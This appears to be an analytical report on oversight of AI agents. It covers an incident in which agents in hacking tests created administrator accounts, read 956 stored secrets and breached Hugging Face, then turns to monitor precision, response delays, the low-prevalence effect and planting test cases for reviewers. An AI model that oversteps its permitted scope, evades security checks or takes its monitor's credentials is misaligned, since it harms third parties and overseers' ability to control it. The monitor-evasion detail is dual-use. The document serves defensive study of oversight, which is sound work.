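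### What staff could have checked on June 27

Judging the June decision fairly means using only evidence that existed that day and that a reasonable check would have found. It also means ignoring the break-in at Hugging Face, which nobody on call could have foreseen in detail.

The strongest such evidence was a pair of administrator accounts that agents had created the evening before, on the service that responders had just identified as a message board and stepping stone. The accounts were more telling than any port sweep because a test that stays within bounds has no reason to create administrators on a shared service. Responders recognised the compromise on July 5, when they examined the service and found an unauthorised account. If they had checked the list of administrators on June 27, they would probably have recognised it then.

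Staff could also have read the message board, where agents were sharing commands and credentials in plain text at the time. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, outside investigators found the agents put less effort into avoiding people than into evading automated security checks. A person who read the messages would therefore have had a good chance of understanding them. OpenAI does not say how much of the board the responders read.

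The on-call staff are harder to blame for not considering the late-May sighting. It was evidence that agents had already got around the internet restrictions, but it could help only if the other team had recorded it somewhere the on-call staff would look.

Hindsight still makes the June decision look worse than it may have been. People are discussing this alert because of what happened afterwards, and OpenAI has not published how many similar alerts its staff traced to hacking tests and correctly closed. If there were hundreds, a rule of stopping every time would have caused hundreds of needless stops. To correct for hindsight, researchers could give the June 27 evidence to experienced responders who don't know the case, mixed with harmless alerts from other hacking tests, and see how many alerts they would escalate.

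In its technical report, OpenAI concludes that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, it says they "should have". The Next Web's headline goes further than either, referring to the signals as a way to prevent the breach.

Stopping the run on June 27 might not have prevented it. On July 5 the company had much stronger evidence and took the service offline, but tests resumed two days later and agents were back on the internet by July 8. Staff had fixed the weakness they knew about without dealing with the agents' tendency to look for other weaknesses. An earlier pause would have helped only if it had led someone to recognise that tendency.

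The June alert could have contributed to that recognition in July. Responders had identified the message board on June 27, yet the leaders handling the next incident did not know it existed. Suppose serious misbehaviour has a prior probability of 1 in 1,000, and the signals from late May, June 27 and July 5 are each ten times as likely if it is happening than if it is not. One signal alone raises the probability to about 1%, while all three together raise it to about 50%. This assumes the signals are independent, but they partly reflected the same behaviour, so the real increase would be smaller. Even so, when staff close an alert as harmless, they need to keep what they learned from it available for the next one.

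### Would the current monitor have helped?

OpenAI had AI monitors that read agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It says its current monitoring system would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before agents breached Hugging Face.

This is plausible. The agents often wrote openly about what they were doing, including one that wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token". Agents that stay within their test have little reason to write this, so the sentence should have a far higher likelihood ratio than a port sweep.

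But we can't infer from the monitor catching a known case how often it would page staff needlessly. Suppose a company does 10,000 test runs a day and one run in a million involves a serious escape, which works out to one escape every 100 days. The three monitors in the table catch every escape.

| Harmless runs that trigger a page | False pages a day | Share of pages that are real |
|---|---|---|
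| 1% | 100 | 0.01% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 0.1% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 1% |

All three monitors would have caught the Hugging Face incident, so OpenAI could truthfully make the same claim about any of them. Staff might respond carefully to one alert a day but quickly become careless with 100 a day.

The incident may also be too easy a test. For its review of past runs, OpenAI used findings from the investigation to improve the monitor's recall (sensitivity) for this kind of behaviour. If the deployed monitor includes those improvements, its success on the same incident is weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar one.

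Hacking tests are especially difficult for such a monitor. OpenAI reports that the classifiers protecting its public products would have flagged high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. Since the test asks for such answers, these flags would not distinguish an agent attacking its assigned target from one attacking another company. A useful monitor has to detect when the agent goes beyond what it is permitted to do.

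OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a newer system with several automated layers and a human response. OpenAI evaluates it with recorded incidents, simulated attacks and audits of current internal traffic. The audits are the best place to look for false pages, because every recorded incident is a case where a page would have been correct.

An earlier page would also have helped only if staff had acted on it. The page OpenAI describes would have come a little over a day before the break-in, but the real alert on June 27 came two weeks before it and the one on July 5 six days before.

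### From flag to stop

On July 19, staff took an alert seriously but still needed more than five and a half hours to act. The monitoring tool raised the alert at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the monitoring tool, and created another administrator account. A delay of this length matters because agents at Hugging Face had taken less than 13 hours to get from running code on one machine to administrator-level access across several computer clusters.

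In the later OpenAI incident from the previous section, a person was reviewing the case within 18 minutes, but nearly 90% of the time until the run stopped came after that. An instant flag would have saved only 15 minutes.

OpenAI's planned changes suggest some reasons for such delays. It is building tools that let responders halt a whole type of test at once, and it is clarifying who can authorize a pause. Timing may also have contributed, since the alerts of June 27, July 5 and July 19 all came on weekends. The break-in at Hugging Face also began on a Saturday, and the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) promises that serious signals will now page someone within minutes "any day of the week".

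For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. It is also working on a way to stop tests automatically if nobody answers the page. Michigan also acted when people didn't answer, but it punished them on that basis, while OpenAI would lose some computing and research time. If missing a serious escape is 1,000 times as bad as an unnecessary pause, pausing after every page would be worthwhile with the most precise monitor in the table, roughly break even with the middle one, and do more harm than good with the least precise. The 30-minute check makes pausing more worthwhile if staff can clear most of the harmless cases in time.

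The effect of the new rule depends on what staff count as a false positive. The June 27 alert was a true positive because agents were sweeping ports. But a responder used to benign triggers could call it a false positive as soon as they traced it to a hacking test, and the rule would then let the run continue. To prevent that, OpenAI would have to require evidence that the agents had stayed within the limits of their test.

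## Airport screening and planted test cases

OpenAI's responders saw attack-like activity in a setting where it usually has a harmless explanation. People who expect a harmless explanation may overlook real trouble, and psychologists have studied this in tasks modelled on airport baggage screening. Airport screeners check every bag, not only flagged ones, but like the people who read AI agents' transcripts, they are looking for something that is almost never there. Airports test their screeners with fictitious weapons, which helps show how much the screeners miss.

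### How rarity increases misses

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner had volunteers look for tools in cluttered artificial images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the images did. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Professionals, including radiologists and trained airport screeners, show it too, according to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*.

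*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people were much readier to answer that nothing was there, in effect raising their threshold for reporting a target, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly. The average effect may be somewhat exaggerated, because smaller studies reported larger shifts and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked usable data.

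Bayes' rule justifies some of this shift. When the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, the prior odds fall from 1:1 to 1:99, so the evidence from an image must be 99 times as strong to give the same probability of a target. Someone who considers misses and false alarms equally bad should therefore answer "present" less often, and will miss a larger share of targets. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, this offsets the lower base rate, and the threshold for answering "present" should be the same as it would be if the base rate were 50% and both errors were equally bad. Missing a bomb is far more than 99 times as bad as searching a bag unnecessarily.

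The low-prevalence effect is therefore not base-rate neglect, because people do respond to the base rate. However, they don't lower their threshold enough to account for the harm a miss could do.

Other misses happen before people weigh any evidence. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which more than half of the misses in the ordinary condition happened because people never looked at the target. People may also press "absent" out of habit because they give that answer so often.

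Detection depends on how often each kind of target appears, as well as on the overall base rate. Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to recognise. Still, someone who often finds minor breaches in agents' transcripts but has never seen sabotage could easily miss it.

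Feedback can make the effect worse. Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift when people learned after every image whether they had been right, probably because nearly all the feedback confirmed that nothing was there. Reviewers who rarely find out whether they were right may therefore be less affected than people in some laboratory studies. In some sorting tasks without feedback, people make the opposite error and start counting milder examples as members of a category that has become rare. Caruso and colleagues report that this has not reliably happened in visual search, but it could affect a reviewer who has to decide what counts as suspicious.

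### Attempts to reduce the effect

Wolfe and other colleagues later tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* recounts that only one helped. The researchers interrupted long stretches in which targets were rare with short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. People then found more of the rare targets but also raised more false alarms.

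Becker and colleagues review several other failures. Showing people which parts of an image they had not yet looked at did not help, and neither did splitting the image in half. The effect disappeared when people had to choose the object most like the target instead of answering yes or no, but it returned when they then had to decide whether that object was a target.

In one experiment by Becker's team, 81 students looked for a T or an O among similar shapes. The researchers scattered 50 extra images with known targets among 150 ordinary ones, which raised the share of images with a target from 20% to 40%. The share of targets that students found in the ordinary images rose from 69% to 74%, with hardly any false alarms.

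The benefit did not depend on telling students whether they had found the added targets, although feedback improved their performance overall. The researchers conclude that the added targets helped mainly by making targets seem more common. In another experiment, people searched for two targets. All the added images contained the same one, and people got no better at finding the other.

These were simple shapes, and the method may not work as well on real images. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people do the screening.

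### Fictitious weapons on real X-rays

Many countries require airports to use a similar method called threat image projection. Software adds a picture of a gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag, and the screener should notice it and call for a search. A screener who spots it learns immediately that it was fake. In the United States, screeners whose detection rate falls below a target must take remedial training.

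GAO's *Aviation Security* (2016) examined how the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs American airport screening, used the results. Some airports had sent no data for a whole year, including nearly 14% of airports in fiscal 2013. A software problem had kept projection switched off on some new X-ray machines for an extended period. Some older machines could not upload results automatically, and staff had not sent the results by hand. The TSA had no process for checking whether every airport had reported.

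The TSA used the data it received to update the pictures. It might replace a weapon that nearly all screeners spotted with a harder one, and check whether a weapon they often missed was unrealistically difficult. This keeps the test useful, but a falling detection rate could then reflect harder pictures instead of worse screeners.

Local managers used the results to choose training for individual screeners, but the TSA had not analysed national trends. GAO recommended that it collect complete data and analyse those trends. In October 2016 the TSA issued new procedures for collecting the results, according to GAO. The detection rates are secret, so outsiders can't tell how well American screeners perform.

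### When screeners recognise the tester

The TSA also tests screeners covertly by sending people through checkpoints with prohibited items. In fiscal 2015 it hired a contractor to repeat these tests at 40 airports where local staff had previously run them. Screeners did worse in the contractor's tests, so the earlier pass rates had probably been too high.

TSA officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret. Staff at 7 of the 10 airports GAO contacted said it was hard to find testers the screeners would not recognise. One small airport used new employees, members of the National Guard and FBI staff. The gap between the local and outside results later narrowed, which officials attributed to better communication with the airports.

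Screeners did far worse in a separate covert test by the Department of Homeland Security in 2015, failing to stop 95% of the dangerous items, according to Live Science's *Mental Bias Puts Airport Security at Risk, and This Tech Could Help*. A covert test covers the whole checkpoint, including body searches and the handling of alarms, so this figure does not measure how well people read X-rays.

GAO examined the subject again in 2019 and concluded that the TSA had improved its covert testing but needed to base more of its tests on risk and address the weaknesses its testing revealed.

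Judging individual screeners on a few tests can also be unfair. A screener who catches 90% of weapons will miss at least two out of ten test weapons about a quarter of the time. GAO had already warned in its 2005 report, also called *Aviation Security*, that covert tests alone were not a comprehensive measure of a screener or an airport.

### What nobody learns from checking only the flags

Airports plant test weapons because a real weapon that a screener misses usually leaves no record. Organisations that review flags have the same problem. If they investigate only the flagged cases, they can measure precision but not sensitivity or the base rate.

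Suppose a system screens 100,000 cases and raises 1,890 flags, and a perfect investigation finds that 900 are correct. Both detectors below fit these results.

| Detector | Correct flags | False flags | Guilty cases never flagged | Sensitivity | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 900 | 990 | 100 | 90% | 1% |
| Poor | 900 | 990 | 8,100 | 10% | 9% |

Precision is 48% in both rows, and investigating the flags more carefully would not help to tell them apart.

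Medical researchers call the resulting error verification bias. It arises when a test's result affects who gets the more thorough examination that establishes the truth. Suppose investigators using the good detector check every flagged case and one in ten of the others. They find the 900 flagged guilty cases and about 10 of the 100 that the detector missed. Dividing 900 by 910 gives a sensitivity of 99%, when the true figure is 90%. If they chose the unflagged cases at random, they can correct this by counting each of the 10 misses ten times. This correction doesn't work if they checked only the unflagged cases that somebody had complained about.

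### Auditing unflagged cases at random

A random audit of unflagged cases can reveal kinds of misbehaviour that nobody anticipated. Its weakness is that it says little about rare ones. If a share p of the unflagged cases is bad, the chance of finding none in a random sample of n is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. This chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. An audit that finds nothing therefore leaves, with 95% confidence, an upper limit of

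p ≤ 3/n.

The table applies this limit to 50 million unflagged transcripts, roughly a week's worth on Anthropic's main internal platform.

| Transcripts read, all clean | Upper limit on the bad share | Bad transcripts that could remain |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 150,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 1,500 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 50 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. But to rule out a rate above one bad transcript in a million, people would have to read 3 million transcripts and find no bad ones. At half an hour each, that would take one person about 750 years of full-time work.

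The formula also assumes that auditors recognise every bad case. If they recognise only half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Bad cases are rare in a random audit, so the auditors could themselves suffer from the low-prevalence effect.

Audits that find something can still give very imprecise results. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes a workload in which 2% of items are defective. A random sample of 100 contains about two defects, so missing one changes the measured detection rate by 50 percentage points. With 40 defects, one miss would change it by only 2.5 points. An organisation without such a set of known defects can make its own.

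### Planting known cases

An organisation that plants its own bad cases among the real ones knows how many it planted and can count how many of them reviewers catch. The 3/n rule applies here too. If reviewers catch 30 out of 30, their miss rate for cases of this kind could still be nearly 10%. They would have to catch 300 out of 300 to bring that upper limit down to 1%.

Planted cases test only the stages they pass through, so the result depends on where they enter the system. Suppose a monitor flags 90% of bad transcripts, an automated filter passes on 80% of those, and human readers recognise 70% of what they receive. Of 30 transcripts planted at the start, about 22 reach the readers, who catch about 15, so the catch rate for the whole chain is 50%. To measure the readers alone, the company has to count only the transcripts that reached them, or plant cases directly in their queue.

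An organisation should plant harmless cases as well. In a test with only guilty cases, the first section's anchored reviewer would score higher than the independent one. Harmless cases would show that the anchored reviewer also confirms far more false flags. University staff could use flagged essays written before ChatGPT as harmless cases.

Planted cases can also help estimate the base rate, but only if they are as hard to catch as real ones. Suppose reviewers confirm 45 real cases in a year and catch 75% of the planted ones. If they catch real cases at the same rate, there were about 60. If real cases are subtler and reviewers catch only 25% of them, there were 180, and the test can't show which estimate is right.

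The most serious objection to planted cases seems to be that their designers can include only misbehaviour they have thought of. Random audits don't have this limitation, so it makes sense to use both. An audit can turn up a new kind of problem, which the organisation can then copy and plant in larger numbers. Banks also sample just below an alert threshold, which is cheaper but provides a narrower range of examples.

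### How a test changes the people taking it

Pistillo and colleagues warn that tests with planted flaws probably overstate how often real flaws are caught, because both people and AI models behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. An organisation could check for this by asking reviewers afterwards which cases they thought were planted. If reviewers can pick out the planted cases, the measured catch rate is probably too high.

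Planted cases change what reviewers are used to seeing, even when they are perfectly disguised. In the earlier one-in-a-million example, someone reading random flags would find a real case only once every 20 to 40 weeks. Planting one case a week would make that person see bad transcripts more than 20 times as often. Becker's results suggest that the reviewer would become more alert, at least to misbehaviour resembling the planted cases.

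This matters less if the planting never stops, because reviewers then do their real work under the same conditions as the test. But a company that plants cases for only a month can't assume its reviewers will keep catching the same share afterwards.

Extra alertness also has a drawback when flags concern people. Wolfe's bursts of common targets increased false alarms, though Becker's scattered targets did not. A few more needless bag searches do little harm, but a misconduct panel that came to overestimate how common cheating is could find more honest students guilty. A university should therefore tell its reviewers the real base rate and exclude planted cases when calculating it.

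### Proposals for testing reviewers of AI agents

Several proposals from 2026 would extend such tests to the people who oversee AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to plant flaws, such as a code change containing a backdoor, throughout their agents' activity. The companies would then report to the government what share got past both the monitors and the human readers. Pistillo and colleagues cite as precedents threat image projection and the US rule that clinical laboratories must analyse samples with known but undisclosed results alongside patients' samples.

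Planted cases would also test the managers who approve major decisions, such as whether to release a model. Agents' proposals for these decisions would sometimes contain a planted flaw, and the company would measure how often managers rejected the flawed proposals. This would be harder to do well. A company makes few decisions of this importance, so managers would see few planted proposals and might recognise them. A manager could also reject a proposal for reasons unrelated to the flaw, so the company would need to ask why.

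*From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) recommends planting both clearly prohibited requests and ones with unclear limits. It also recommends measuring how long reviewers take, how much work they have, and how often they correctly refuse. Recording the time would help show whether a poor result came from too little time per case or from something reviewers could not see however long they looked.

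*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government by Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), proposes a test that needs no planted misbehaviour. Reviewers would look at a sample of finished work by groups of agents and reconstruct what happened, why, and where someone could have intervened. The organisation would score their accuracy, speed and confidence. This tests whether reviewers understand what they read, which they need to do before they can spot anything wrong. It doesn't show whether they would notice sabotage during an ordinary week, because in the test they have been told to look closely.

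Even a small team would have time to test the people who read monitors' flags. At Anthropic's rate of about 50 transcripts a week, 300 planted cases spread over a year would be about 12% of the reading.
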